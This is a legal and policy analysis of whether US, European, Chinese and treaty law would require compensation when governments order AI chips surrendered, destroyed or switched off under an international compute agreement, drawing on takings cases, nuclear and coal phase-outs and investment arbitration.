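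The Court ruled that the family owed neither sum, because the government must pay when it takes a car just as when it takes a home. The growers' right to any profit left over from the surrendered raisins did not excuse the government from paying. The Court also rejected the argument that growers who disliked the rule could have sold their grapes for wine.

Even a brief occupation of property can be a physical taking. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a California rule that let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The organizers took nothing away, but the Court treated their access as a physical taking because the farmers had lost the right to keep them out.

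For most regulation, courts use a test from a 1978 case about Grand Central Terminal. New York City had refused to let the Penn Central company build an office tower above the station, a protected landmark. The Supreme Court considered the economic impact on the company, how much the rule upset the expectations behind its investment, and the character of the government's action. An action that resembles a seizure counts against the government more than a general program that spreads burdens widely. Penn Central lost, partly because it could keep using the station as before.

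The Civitas Institute criticizes the Court for weighing what the company lost against what it kept, instead of making the city pay for whatever it took. The choice would matter for the hypothetical operator with 100,000 chips if it had to switch off half of them. Its loss would be total when measured against only those 50,000 chips, which would earn nothing, and half when measured against all 100,000. If scarcity raised the rent on the chips still running, the operator might lose nothing overall.

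Landowners can avoid this test if a regulation leaves their land with no economic use. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a man had bought two beachfront lots to build houses on, and two years later the state banned building there. A trial court found that the ban made the lots worthless. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the state had to pay unless older principles of property or nuisance law already prevented him from building.

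The Court added a caveat for personal property, meaning movable things as opposed to land. Its owners should expect that a new regulation might make it worthless, because states have long had a high degree of control over commerce. In *Horne*, the Court later limited this caveat to regulation, reasoning that people still do not expect the government to take their belongings away. The caveat therefore weakens an owner's claim to compensation for chips that must be switched off, but not for chips that must be handed in.

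### Cases in which owners received nothing

*Per Se Non-Takings*, a Texas Law Review article, finds that courts use fixed rules to reject a surprisingly wide range of takings claims, although commentators often associate such rules with victories for owners. Many of the government's best precedents involve property that officials considered dangerous.

In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a state ban on making alcohol cut the value of Peter Mugler's brewery from $10,000 to $2,500. The Supreme Court ruled that Kansas owed him nothing, because it had stopped a harmful use of the building without taking the building itself. Mugler could still use it for any lawful business. A data center that had to stop training advanced models but could do other work would be in much the same position.

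*Miller v. Schoene* (1928) is more useful to a government that wants to destroy chips. Virginia ordered owners to cut down red cedars that carried a fungus harmful to nearby apple orchards. The Court allowed the state to destroy one kind of property to save another it considered more valuable, without paying for the trees. But the owners kept the wood, whereas a shredded chip leaves almost nothing. The danger was also easier to trace to particular owners than the danger from AI chips, since the cedars could infect orchards within about two miles.

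The Court later questioned this reasoning in *Lucas*, warning that a judge can describe the same rule as preventing a harm or as providing a benefit. A mandated cut in chips, for example, could be described as preventing a disaster or as giving the public extra safety. If the government could avoid paying by describing a rule as preventing harm, it would hardly ever have to pay.

*Andrus v. Allard* (1979) concerned a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, including old objects that traders had acquired legally. The traders lost their main way of making money from the objects, but they could still keep them, give them away or leave them to their heirs. The Court found no taking, and stressed that the government had not made the traders surrender the objects.

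A case from the Second World War shows how much more freedom the government has in a crisis. In 1942, officials closed most American gold mines for almost three years so that miners would move to copper and other metals the military needed. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Company* (1958), the Supreme Court refused the owners payment because the government had never occupied the mines or used their equipment. This is the closest precedent for an order to switch chips off, but the gold was still in the ground after the war, whereas a chip left idle for three years would have lost most of its value.

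*United States v. Caltex* (1952) concerned oil terminals in Manila that the US Army blew up in December 1941 to keep them from the advancing Japanese. The government paid for the oil and vehicles the Army had used or destroyed but refused to pay for the terminals, and the Court upheld that refusal. Musser notes that courts may excuse the government from paying when it takes property in an emergency. A cut that two governments had negotiated for months would be hard to present as an emergency. *Caltex* would fit much better if officials found a hidden cluster about to train a forbidden model and destroyed it the same night.

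### The bump stock cases

The recent federal case closest to an order to destroy AI chips is the ban on bump stocks, attachments that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost like a machine gun. Owners had bought them openly, and regulators had repeatedly said they were legal. After a gunman used rifles with bump stocks to kill 58 people in Las Vegas in 2017, the Justice Department reclassified the devices as machine guns, which Congress had banned in 1986 except for those people already owned lawfully. Owners had 90 days to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in, and the government paid them nothing.

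Kaplan (2019), the first judge to consider the claims, rejected them in *McCutchen et al v. USA* because the government issued the rule under its police power to protect public safety. She also reasoned that an order to destroy property does not "take" it.

The owners lost on appeal for a different reason. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most large takings claims against the federal government, ruled that the owners had never had a right to keep their bump stocks. They had accepted for the purposes of the case that the new rule correctly interpreted the 1986 ban, which meant that the ban had limited their ownership from the day they bought the devices. Earlier letters from regulators saying the devices were legal did not change this, because the agency had publicly warned that it could correct such letters.

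The appeals court deliberately left open the two questions that matter most for chips: whether the government must pay when it newly bans possession of something for safety reasons, and whether an order to destroy property counts as a physical taking. The judges did point out a problem with the police-power defense. The Supreme Court has defined "public use" as broadly as the police power, so if the government never had to pay when using that power, it would be hard to see when it would ever have to pay.

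Judge Evan Wallach agreed with the result but would have relied on the police power. His reasoning concerned dangerous and unusual weapons that criminal law already prohibited. Even his version of the defense would be hard to extend to processors that companies use for drug research and office software.

In 2024, the Supreme Court decided in *Garland v. Cargill* that bump stocks are not machine guns and struck down the rule. The 1986 ban had therefore never limited these owners' rights. The Court of Federal Claims, which tries large money claims against the United States, reopened a lawsuit it had dismissed. The government argued that its agents had not seized anything, but the court answered that a legal requirement is enough, according to Inverse Condemnation (2025), a property law blog. As in *Horne*, the government had made a formal demand and backed it with penalties.

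In June, Smith (2026) let the inventor of modern bump stocks and his company, Slide Fire, pursue a similar claim in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*. They say they destroyed more than 85,000 devices worth $350 to $1,200 each, or between $30 million and $102 million in total. Smith decided only that the claim could proceed. No one has yet received an award, and the Federal Circuit could still disagree. In another case, a federal district court found that a state ban on bump stocks was not a taking (Inverse Condemnation, 2026).

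Chip owners would start from a better position than the bump stock owners did in 2021, because no US law bans the possession of AI chips. Export controls restrict where owners may send chips and have cost chipmakers billions without compensation, but they do not limit the right to keep a chip in an American data center.

If a president orders a cut under a doubtful reading of an old law, the government could owe compensation even if courts later strike the order down. In Smith, the court ruled that the bump stock rule could be a taking even though the agency had no power to make it. If courts struck down a chip order after a year, owners might already have destroyed their chips, and the government would have to pay for a cut that its rival might no longer have to match.

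### When the order carries out an international agreement

The Constitution still applies when the government acts under a treaty, but courts allow more room for diplomacy. The main case is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To end the hostage crisis with Iran, the United States agreed to stop Americans' lawsuits against Iran in US courts and send the claims to a new tribunal in The Hague. Dames & Moore, an engineering company, said Iran owed it about $3.4 million for work on a planned nuclear plant. It had obtained court orders, called attachments, that held Iranian banks' assets as security. President Carter canceled the attachments, and President Reagan suspended the lawsuits.

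The Supreme Court upheld both actions. *McCutchen v. United States* explains that canceling the attachments was not a taking because the regulations required the company to have a license for them, which the government could revoke at any time. The Court left open the harder question of whether suspending the underlying claim was a taking. The company might still recover everything from the tribunal, and if it did not, it could sue the United States. Justice Lewis Powell added that the government must pay when it uses the lawful claims of a few citizens as "bargaining chips" in foreign policy.

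Later claimants have found such claims difficult to win. In 2018, the Federal Circuit rejected a claim by the family of a man killed in the 1989 bombing of a French airliner. The family had sued Libya successfully in a US court before the US government settled all such claims. The settlement included money for victims, and without diplomacy the family might never have collected anything from Libya.

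An American chip owner would have a better case than the claimants in the Iran settlement because it would own a working machine in the United States, while they held uncertain claims against a foreign government. An agreement with China also would not give the owner another way to get paid unless the negotiators included one. They could do so by creating a claims tribunal and a fund, as the Iran settlement did. A tribunal would pay owners faster, but if it paid them too little, they might still sue for the rest.

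### Four orders to the same operator

Half of the hypothetical operator's chips are worth about $800 million, based on the two years of rent they can still earn. Whether the Constitution would require payment for them depends on what the government orders the operator to do with them.

| Order | Best precedent for the operator | Best precedent for the government | Chance of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
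| Surrender the chips | *Horne* | *Caltex*, but only in an emergency | Very good |
| Destroy them on site | Bump stock rulings of 2025 and 2026 | *Miller v. Schoene* | Fairly good, but unsettled |
| Keep them switched off | *Lucas* | *Central Eureka* | Poor, though better if the order is permanent |
| Admit inspectors | *Cedar Point* | An exception in *Cedar Point* for licensed businesses | Poor for entry, better for lost trade secrets |

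An operator's claim to compensation is strongest if it must surrender its chips. The government would receive the chips and decide what to do with them, as it did with the raisins in *Horne*. Under *Horne*, a demand to hand over property is a taking whatever the other circumstances. The government could argue that advanced AI, unlike raisins, is dangerous, but a good public purpose does not remove the duty to pay.

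If the operator has to shred the chips itself, the government gains no hardware and can argue that it has taken nothing. The recent bump stock rulings sensibly reject this argument, since an owner loses the same rights whether the company or the state destroys the chips. But the Federal Circuit hasn't decided the point, and *Miller v. Schoene* is still good law.

Justice Clarence Thomas argued in *Horne* that the government may take property only if it uses the property itself or gives the public a right to use it. On that view, officials could not force an owner to give up chips for destruction even if they paid the full price. Current law, however, accepts almost any public purpose.

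An order to switch the chips off leaves the operator with title and possession, so courts would probably apply the *Penn Central* factors, and all three could favor the government. The operator can still run half its chips, and those may earn more than before. It bought the chips after years of public warnings about AI, though also while governments were encouraging the industry to build. The order would apply to a whole industry for the sake of safety. The operator's best reply is that a permanent shutdown makes the idle chips worthless, but judges disagree about whether the total-loss rule in *Lucas* applies to personal property at all, as *McCutchen v. United States* shows.

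The length of the shutdown also matters. When planners halted building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months, the Supreme Court refused to treat the pause as an automatic taking, since land regains its value when a ban ends. The operator's chips have only 24 months of earnings left, so a 32-month pause would eliminate all of those earnings. Smith considers it important whether the government designed a ban to be permanent. A court that looked only at the stated length of a shutdown would miss most of the harm to chip owners.

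The government therefore has a legal reason to prefer a long shutdown over making owners surrender their chips. *Horne* accepts that taking raisins and limiting their production could cost a grower the same amount, but requires payment only for the taking. A shutdown enforced with inspectors and power switches might save taxpayers hundreds of billions of dollars while leaving owners little better off than if they had handed in their chips.

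A lawsuit over a county's moratorium on data centers may offer an early sign of how judges treat such restrictions. According to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026), the company RCM Hill is seeking $100 million from Hill County, arguing that the moratorium is an automatic taking or, failing that, a taking under the Penn Central factors. The case concerns land that the owner cannot develop, so it would be more relevant to canceled data centers than to chips already running.

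Inspectors who enter a data center resemble the union organizers in *Cedar Point*, but the Court treated ordinary government inspections differently. According to Howe's *Court holds that regulation guaranteeing union access*, Chief Justice John Roberts said governments may require health and safety inspections as a condition of permits and licenses. A law that licensed large data centers on condition of inspection would probably be safe from a takings claim. Chinese inspectors, whom the MIRI draft would give a role in approving training runs, are a less familiar case. The 1998 law that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect in the United States addresses a similar problem by letting companies claim compensation from the US government if an international inspector's actions take their property.

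The information inspectors learn could be worth far more than the space they occupy. In 1984, the Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* that trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause. Musser points out that trade secret law is often the only legal protection for an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and that public disclosure destroys this protection. Inspectors who count chips and read power meters would learn little of value, but the government could owe a company a very large sum if an inspector passed its training methods to a competitor.

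### What a court would award

Compensation is usually the property's market value at the time of the taking, regardless of what the operator paid for it or its value in the operator's accounts. On the figures above, an operator that surrendered 50,000 chips would be awarded about $800 million, plus interest if the government paid late. Awards come from the Judgment Fund, a standing source of federal money for court judgments, so taxpayers would pay even if Congress had set nothing aside.

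Courts would probably value the chips at their price before news of the cut raised it. *Horne* cites a 1943 case in which the Supreme Court ignored an increase in land prices caused by speculation about what the government would pay. The same reasoning should exclude a jump in chip prices caused by the order. For a 50% cut across the United States, excluding that jump could keep the middle estimate of the bill near $200 billion instead of $400 billion.

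How to set compensation is less clear when the cut makes the operator's other chips more valuable. The government raised this issue in *Horne*, where holding back some raisins was supposed to raise the price of the rest. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan, thought a court should subtract that gain from the award. The five-justice majority refused, though partly because the government had already valued the raisins when it set the fine. The table shows how much subtracting the gain would change the operator's compensation if rents changed for two years.

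| Rent after an industry-wide cut | Value of surrendered chips | Gain on the 50,000 chips it keeps | Award without a deduction | Award with Breyer's deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $800 million | None | $800 million | $800 million |
| Up 41% | $800 million | $414 million | $800 million | $386 million |
| Doubled | $800 million | $1 billion | $800 million | Nothing |

The majority's rule is simpler, but under it chip owners could be paid for a loss they had already recovered from their customers. Government lawyers would have good reason to ask the Court to reconsider the question.

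When the government takes property, it usually doesn't have to compensate the owner for lost business. Smith describes a 1925 case in which the government took a farmer's land for a weapons testing ground. It had to pay for the land, but not for the corn-growing and canning business the farmer lost with it. The operator could therefore recover the price of its chips, which already reflects the rent they would earn, but probably not the profits it hoped to make by expanding. It would also struggle to recover the value of its half-empty building and oversized grid connection if the government ordered it to give up only the chips.

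Smith let Slide Fire claim the cost of destroying its bump stocks because the company had spent money that the government would otherwise have spent itself. But that claim depends on the rule having been unlawful. An operator that destroyed 50,000 chips at $500 each would spend $25 million, and it could not recover that money on the same argument if the order was valid.

A court award would also take many years. The raisin case lasted more than a decade. The Modern Sportsman lawsuit over bump stocks began in March 2019, and in 2026 the two sides were still arguing over which claims were valid. A hyperscaler could wait that long, but a neocloud might go bankrupt first and leave the claim to its creditors. Owners generally cannot use the Takings Clause to stop a federal order, because the clause entitles them to money afterward. They could still ask a judge to block the order by arguing that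 Congress never authorized it.

### Claims by lenders, landlords and customers

The lender has the best claim after the owner. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), companies had supplied materials for Navy boats and held liens on the unfinished hulls, which gave them a right to payment from the hulls' value. The builder defaulted and the government took the hulls, making the liens impossible to enforce. The Supreme Court ruled that the government had to compensate the suppliers. It said the Takings Clause is meant to prevent the government from making a few people carry burdens that the public should share.

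The operator's lender could use *Armstrong* to claim a share of the award, but the lender's claim would not increase the total much, if at all. The government would pay the value of the chips, and the lender and the operator would divide the money. The government would not have to cover the $400 million by which the operator's debt already exceeded that value.

Customers would have a much harder time getting compensation. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of plate. A trading company called Omnia had a contract to buy some of that steel cheaply and lost a large profit. In *Omnia Commercial Company v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court refused Omnia compensation because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. An AI developer that had reserved computing capacity on the operator's chips would be in the same position.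 It might be able to sue the operator, depending on the contract, but probably not the government.

More recent cases support the same conclusion. Smith cites the security company Huntleigh, which received nothing after it lost its contracts with airlines when the federal government took over airport screening following the September 11, 2001 attacks. The Taylors, who had leased their land for a wind farm next to an Air Force base, also received nothing. The wind company ended their lease after the Air Force suggested that the project would not get the aviation approval it needed. A landlord whose tenant left after a chip cut would have a similar problem, as would a utility that had built a substation for the site.

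The outcome might differ if the government canceled the contracts directly. A brief from the Manhattan Institute (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review a Federal Circuit decision that, according to the brief, would let the government end private contract rights without paying for them. If that decision stands, Congress could release operators from their obligations to customers without compensating the customers.

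Chipmakers might seek compensation for their patents. Smith ruled that patents are property and let Slide Fire pursue a claim that the ban had made its ten patents useless. Musser is less certain, noting that in 2006 the Federal Circuit rejected a constitutional claim over patent infringement and that the Supreme Court has called patents "public franchises." Even under Smith's approach, Nvidia could not recover ordinary lost sales. It would have to show that a ban on making AI chips had destroyed most of the value of its patents, many of which are also useful in other processors.

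### Limiting claims before companies buy

Congress could reduce future claims by changing the law before companies buy more chips. In *McCutchen v. United States*, the ban limited the owners' rights because it predated the bump stocks. A statute could similarly let the government order owners to surrender, without payment, any AI chip sold after a certain date. Buyers would then have fewer rights in these chips than in ordinary ones and would presumably pay less for them. The statute would need to describe the chips and the order precisely, since the Federal Circuit has held that a broad law authorizing future regulation does not limit owners' rights in this way.

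Congress could not avoid paying for chips that companies already own by making their surrender a condition of a license. Suppose it required a license to run any data center and gave one only to operators that surrendered half their chips. In *Horne*, the government had demanded 47% of a raisin crop in return for permission to sell the rest, and the Court refused to call that permission a benefit. The Court distinguished *Monsanto*, in which companies had to submit safety data to get a license to sell pesticides, on the ground that raisins are "a healthy snack" and not dangerous like pesticides. Chips are arguably closer to pesticides, but surrendering half of them is a far greater demand than handing over test results.

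When Congress banned new machine guns in 1986, it let people keep the ones they lawfully owned, which Smith believes was partly to avoid paying large sums in compensation. A similar exemption for existing chips would leave today's stock running. Congress would do better to write a compensation process for those chips into the law. Musser recommends one for AI trade secrets, because in *Monsanto* the Supreme Court accepted a scheme that sent disputes over value to arbitration before owners could go to court. An arbitrator with recent sale prices could value 50,000 identical chips much faster than a judge could decide whether the government had taken them.

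## What other countries' law and investment treaties would require

If a foreign government ordered owners to give up their AI chips, they would have to rely on the law of the country where the chips are, because the Fifth Amendment would not apply. Some foreign owners could also sue under an investment treaty. Europe has the most useful precedents because several of its governments have shut down power plants that were legal when built.

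### European property law

The European Convention on Human Rights protects property in more than 40 countries. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a similar rule, and Dutch judges treat the two as identical.

The European Court of Human Rights distinguishes a deprivation of property, which ends the owner's rights, from a control of use, which limits what the owner may do. A state that deprives an owner of property normally has to pay an amount reasonably related to its value. If the state only controls the property's use, the lack of compensation is only one factor in deciding whether it struck a fair balance between the owner and the public. The court also considers whether the owner could have expected the rule and whether a milder one would have worked.

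An order to surrender chips would probably count as a deprivation, and an order to switch them off would probably count as a control of use. An order to destroy them is harder to classify. In 2019, the court treated Belgium's compulsory slaughter of infected cattle as a control of use and accepted that the owner received no compensation. But that owner had broken animal health rules, whereas most chip owners would have done nothing wrong. Chip owners could cite a 2020 case in which Bulgarian authorities kept a man's server for more than seven months while investigating other people. The court ruled against Bulgaria, noting that officials could have copied the data and returned the machine. A chip owner could argue that supervising the chips would have made destroying them unnecessary.

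European governments can sometimes pay less than market value. When a state nationalizes a whole industry, the European Court of Human Rights gives it wide discretion over compensation, and a government taking half of a country's chips would surely ask for the same discretion. In other respects, owners may do better than in the United States. The court has faulted governments for setting compensation that ignored a business on the land they took, such as a quarry, or the harm to the owner's remaining property. A data center operator left with a half-empty building could therefore try to claim for the building as well as the chips.

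The court has also objected to a Greek rule which presumed that owners gained when part of their land was expropriated and did not let them show otherwise. A government that wanted to deduct from an operator's compensation the extra rent earned on its remaining chips would probably have to let the operator dispute the figure.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany decided in 2002 to end nuclear power. It set no closing dates but gave each plant a fixed allowance of electricity still to be generated, which owners could transfer to newer plants. In December 2010, a new government raised the allowances enough to keep the plants running for an average of 12 more years. Three months later, a tsunami caused the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. Germany ordered its eight oldest operating units to shut down for three months and then barred them from restarting, according to World Nuclear News'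 *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim* (2016). A law of July 2011 canceled the 2010 increase and required every plant to close by a set date, the last by the end of 2022.

Energy companies challenged the law in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld most of it in *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016). The court found no expropriation, because expropriation under German law requires that the state or someone else acquire the property, and nobody had. By that reasoning, an order to shred chips would not be an expropriation either. But a law that only restricts property must still be proportionate, and sometimes it is proportionate only if the state pays compensation.

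| What the companies lost | Did the state have to make up for it? | The court's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The extra output granted in 2010 | No | It was a political decision that the companies had not earned, and they had had little time to adapt to it |
| Output from the 2002 allowance that two companies could no longer use | Yes | The allowance was itself compensation for the original phase-out, and competitors could use all of theirs |
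| Investments made between December 8, 2010, and March 16, 2011, because of the extension | Yes | Parliament had encouraged them and then reversed itself within the same term |

The state could meet these obligations with money, longer operating times or another arrangement. The court also let Germany react to Fukushima even though the accident revealed no new danger in German plants. It reasoned that the state could take a change in public concern into account when a technology is this risky. A government might use this reasoning to defend a cut in AI chips after an accident abroad.

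Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, but it never took effect, and in 2020 the court ruled that lawmakers still had to act. The companies settled in March 2021 for about €2.43 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON's nuclear subsidiary €42.5 million, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Most of the money compensated the companies for lost output. Greentech Media reported that the EnBW and E.ON payments, and part of RWE's, covered wasted investments.

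Vattenfall is owned by the Swedish state, so it could also sue Germany before an international tribunal. It sued in 2012 under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investments in energy, and reportedly sought €4.7 billion. The settlement ended the case before the tribunal decided whether Germany owed anything. Vattenfall's chief executive called the deal a "conservative implementation of the court decisions in Germany," according to S&P Global. RWE, a German company with no such treaty claim, was also paid for lost output. The constitutional ruling therefore seems to explain the settlement better than the arbitration, although the arbitration may have put pressure on the government.

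The case suggests that chip owners would have a stronger claim to compensation if the government had made them a specific promise. If a government licensed a data center for five years in return for its owner giving up older chips, then closed it after two, the owner would have a good claim for the remaining three years. An owner who had only expected a favorable policy to last would have a weak claim. The companies in the case waited almost ten years for their money, which is longer than most AI chips stay in use.

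### How a foreign investor sues a state

Governments have signed thousands of investment treaties, most of them between two countries. Each side promises to treat the other's investors fairly, not to discriminate against them and to pay if it expropriates their property. Most treaties also let an investor take a dispute to arbitration without asking its own government.

The investor notifies the host state and usually waits several months for talks. It can then file a claim, often at ICSID, the World Bank's center for investment disputes. The investor and the state typically choose one arbitrator each, and a third presides. The tribunal can award money but rarely orders a state to withdraw a law. If the state refuses to pay, the investor can ask courts in other countries to seize some of the state's commercial property.

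Investors have the clearest claim to compensation when a government seizes their property outright. A tribunal ordered Russia to pay the Ukrainian energy company Naftogaz $5 billion for assets in occupied Crimea, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's appeal, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Dutch Supreme Court dismisses Russia's appeal in Naftogaz's $5 billion arbitration case*. A permanent order to switch off chips could qualify as indirect expropriation, in which the owner keeps title but government action destroys most of the property's value.

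Tribunals often allow states to regulate for public welfare without paying compensation, if the regulation is adopted in good faith, proportionate and non-discriminatory. The best-known example is *Philip Morris v. Uruguay*. Uruguay required health warnings to cover 80% of a cigarette pack and let each brand sell only one variety. Philip Morris, which had to withdraw seven of its 13 varieties, claimed about $22 million under a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. In 2016, the tribunal rejected the claim and ordered the company to pay $7 million toward Uruguay's legal costs. It found that the rules were a valid use of the police power and that the business had kept most of its value.

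Uruguay's rules still let the company sell cigarettes, so the case helps a government that puts chips under supervision more than one that destroys them. As in US law, a good purpose does not excuse a state from paying for what it openly takes. In 2000, a tribunal ordered Costa Rica to pay $16 million for land it had expropriated for a national park. Recent US treaties identify indirect expropriation using nearly the same three factors as *Penn Central*, and add that public welfare rules count as indirect expropriation only in rare circumstances. Under those treaties, an American chip owner abroad would find it about as hard to win compensation for such rules as one at home.

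### The Dutch coal ban

In December 2019, the Netherlands banned burning coal to generate electricity but allowed the newest plants to continue until 2030. It offered no general compensation. The German companies RWE and Uniper sued in Dutch courts and also brought ICSID claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, seeking €2.4 billion in total, according to the campaign group SOMO.

The arbitration claims ended before any tribunal decided whether the ban was fair. The EU's top court had ruled that investors from one EU country cannot use this kind of arbitration against another, and German courts applied that ruling to RWE and Uniper. Uniper withdrew its claim at the German state's request. RWE dropped its claim in October 2023 after losing in Germany's highest civil court (IISD, *High-profile coal phase-out intra-EU arbitration discontinued*, 2024).

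The companies also lost in The Hague, in 2022 and again on appeal in June 2025. The appeal judgment on Uniper, published by italaw, concerns a plant in Rotterdam that Uniper decided to build in 2009. Uniper argued that the ban would make the plant worthless. The judges looked at the business as a whole and found no deprivation, because even if the plant had to close, Uniper would keep a lease of more than 79 years on a well-placed industrial site. A data center owner that lost its chips but kept a building with a large power connection could lose for the same reason, unless the state formally took the chips.

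The judges gave most weight to what Uniper could have foreseen. Before 2009, Dutch ministers had repeatedly said that new coal plants would be acceptable only if they drastically cut their emissions, for example by capturing the carbon dioxide. Uniper argued that the government had also encouraged it to build, but the court ruled that Uniper, as a large professional investor, had taken a known risk and had to bear the loss, however serious. In the companion case over RWE's Amer plant, the Hague appeal court also refused compensation (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2025). That plant had already switched to biomass, and the court attributed its expected losses mainly to the end of a subsidy.

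In their warnings, Dutch ministers named the type of plant and the condition it had to meet. Public warnings about AI have been vaguer, so a government that wants to use the Dutch defense should put an equally specific warning in its data center permits now.

Uniper also had ten years to prepare, and its plant will have run for about 15 years when the ban begins, or about 38% of an assumed 40-year life. The same share of a four-year chip life is 18 months. A short notice period could therefore be fair for chips, though judges used to power plants might disagree.

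### Who decides what counts as security

Many treaties let a state do what is necessary to protect its essential security, and the wording determines who judges what is necessary. The 1991 treaty between the United States and Argentina covers "necessary" measures, so tribunals decided for themselves whether Argentina's emergency measures in its 2001 financial crisis met that test. One rejected the defense and awarded the American company CMS $133 million. Another excused Argentina for about 17 months of the same crisis.

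The exception in newer US treaties covers measures that a state "considers necessary." Lawyers call such a clause self-judging because it leaves the decision largely to the state, although a tribunal may still check that the state is acting in good faith. The trade agreement between the United States and South Korea goes further by requiring the tribunal to find that the exception applies if either government invokes it.

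A case against India shows how a tribunal might divide chips between military and civilian uses. India canceled a satellite company's right to use radio spectrum, partly because the Indian armed forces wanted the frequencies. In 2016, the tribunal accepted the security defense for the 60% of the spectrum reserved for military needs and held India liable for the other 40%. A government that destroyed chips to prevent dangerous AI could argue that every chip was a threat, but a tribunal with the power to review that claim might reject it for a cluster that served hospitals.

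Some older treaties have no security exception. Under those, a state can still plead necessity under general international law, but it must show that its action was the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger. A state would have trouble meeting that test for a planned cut, and it would have similar trouble with the emergency defense in US law.

### China

Article 13 of China's constitution lets the state expropriate or requisition private property in the public interest and requires it to compensate the owner. Expropriation is permanent, while requisition is meant to be temporary. The Civil Code allows officials to requisition movable property in emergencies such as disasters and epidemics. They must return it afterward and pay for its use and for any damage or loss. The code's general rule requires "fair and reasonable" compensation, but its detailed rules on expropriation cover land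 and buildings, not equipment such as chips.

Under China's Foreign Investment Law of 2020, the state may expropriate foreign investments only in special circumstances, and the law's regulations require prompt payment at market value. The written standard is therefore clearer for foreign owners than for Chinese ones. Few foreign owners would benefit, because American cloud companies serve China mostly through local partners.

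Owners would have trouble enforcing these rules in court. Chinese courts cannot strike down a law as unconstitutional. The Administrative Litigation Law also bars lawsuits over acts of state in defense and foreign affairs and over orders that apply generally. A nationwide order to carry out an agreement with the United States could fall under both exclusions. Some owners would not want to sue anyway. The state controls the three big telecom companies, which run many data centers, so paying them would move money from one public account to another. Alibaba and Tencent are private, but they depend on official goodwill.

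China's 2021 crackdown on bitcoin mining is the best guide to what might happen. Bitcoin mines are buildings full of specialized chips, and China then had nearly half of the world's mining capacity. Authorities closed the mines within months and set up no general compensation scheme. Many owners moved their machines to Kazakhstan or the United States, but a chip agreement would forbid such transfers. Beijing might still pay AI companies, because it values their work far more than it valued bitcoin. But the choice would be political, and American negotiators could not assume that Chinese owners would be paid just because China's constitution provides for compensation.

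### Which data centers have treaty cover

The United States has no investment treaty with China, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kuwait. The state funds of the four Gulf countries are among the largest foreign investors in American data centers. Those funds would have to rely on the Fifth Amendment, which also protects foreign owners.

| Investor and project | Treaty that lets the investor sue the host state |
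|---|---|
| MGX of Abu Dhabi, in Stargate in the United States | None |
| SoftBank of Japan, in Stargate in the United States | None |
| Kuwait's state fund, in a group buying Aligned Data Centers in the United States | None |
| Temasek of Singapore, in the same group | US–Singapore trade agreement, with a self-judging security exception |
| MGX, in a planned AI campus near Paris | France–UAE treaty |
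| Microsoft, in data centers in the UAE | None between the United States and the UAE |
| Bridge Data Centres of Singapore, in Malaysia | Southeast Asian investment agreement, if the company does real business in Singapore |

Two funds in the same American project could therefore have different rights. Even Temasek may not be protected, because it invested through a group and would have to show that its stake counts as an investment under the agreement.

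Companies can improve their position by owning a project through a subsidiary in a country with a suitable treaty. Microsoft's entry in the table could change if it held its UAE data centers that way. But a chip owner that waited to do this until governments announced a cut would probably be too late. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company after Australia had announced plain packaging for cigarettes, then sued under Hong Kong's treaty. In 2015, the tribunal dismissed the claim as an abuse of rights.

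### What a chip agreement could say about claims

Governments that agree to a cut could also agree to bar investment claims over it. The Trans-Pacific trade agreement lets members block such claims over tobacco rules, and a chip agreement could copy that clause. A waiver between the United States and China alone would achieve little, because they have no investment treaty with each other. The UAE, Singapore and other countries where investors are based would have to join. A country that leaves a treaty can still face claims, since many treaties protect existing investments for another 10 or 20 years. In 2020, 23 EU countries avoided this by jointly ending both their treaties with one another and those extra years of protection.

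A waiver would not remove rights under national constitutions or the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Dames & Moore*, the US Supreme Court left open whether owners who lose claims through a waiver could demand payment from their own government.

Another option is a lump-sum settlement, in which one government pays another, which divides the money among its citizens. The United States and China did this in 1979, when China agreed to pay $80.5 million for American property it had taken after the 1949 revolution. A US commission had approved claims worth about $197 million, so owners received roughly 41 cents on the dollar, before interest. A lump sum is quick and gives the paying government a fixed bill, but owners bear any shortfall. It would suit a country where foreigners own few chips.

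A claims tribunal decides what each owner should get. The United States and Iran set one up in The Hague in 1981, with three American members, three Iranians and three from other countries. Iran put $1 billion of its previously frozen assets into a security account and had to refill it whenever the balance fell below $500 million. Americans filed about 4,700 claims within a year, and the tribunal awarded them more than $2.5 billion. The two governments settled the smaller claims as a group in 1990 for $105 million. The tribunal took until the 1990s to resolve most of the large private claims, and disputes between the governments continued for decades after that.

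A chip tribunal could work faster if the agreement set prices in advance, so that the tribunal had to decide only who owned the chips and who had lent against them. But it would have no frozen assets to draw on, so governments would need to deposit money before owners gave up their chips. Governments should also make the tribunal the only place to bring treaty claims, or owners could be paid there and sue again elsewhere.

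### When only foreign owners are paid

Investment treaties forbid a state from treating foreign investors worse than its own companies, but not from treating them better. Suppose a European country orders a data center to destroy 20,000 chips worth $16,000 each, and a Gulf fund and a local company each own half of them. If the fund wins its treaty claim and local courts call the order a control of use, the fund could receive $160 million and the local company nothing.

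Local companies would have reason to move their ownership abroad before any cut, and voters might resent a scheme that paid a foreign state's fund but not a local employer. The local company could also argue that the unequal treatment was unlawful. Germany's constitutional court objected in 2016 partly because the closing dates for nuclear plants had left two companies worse off than their competitors, though the court was not comparing foreign owners with German ones.

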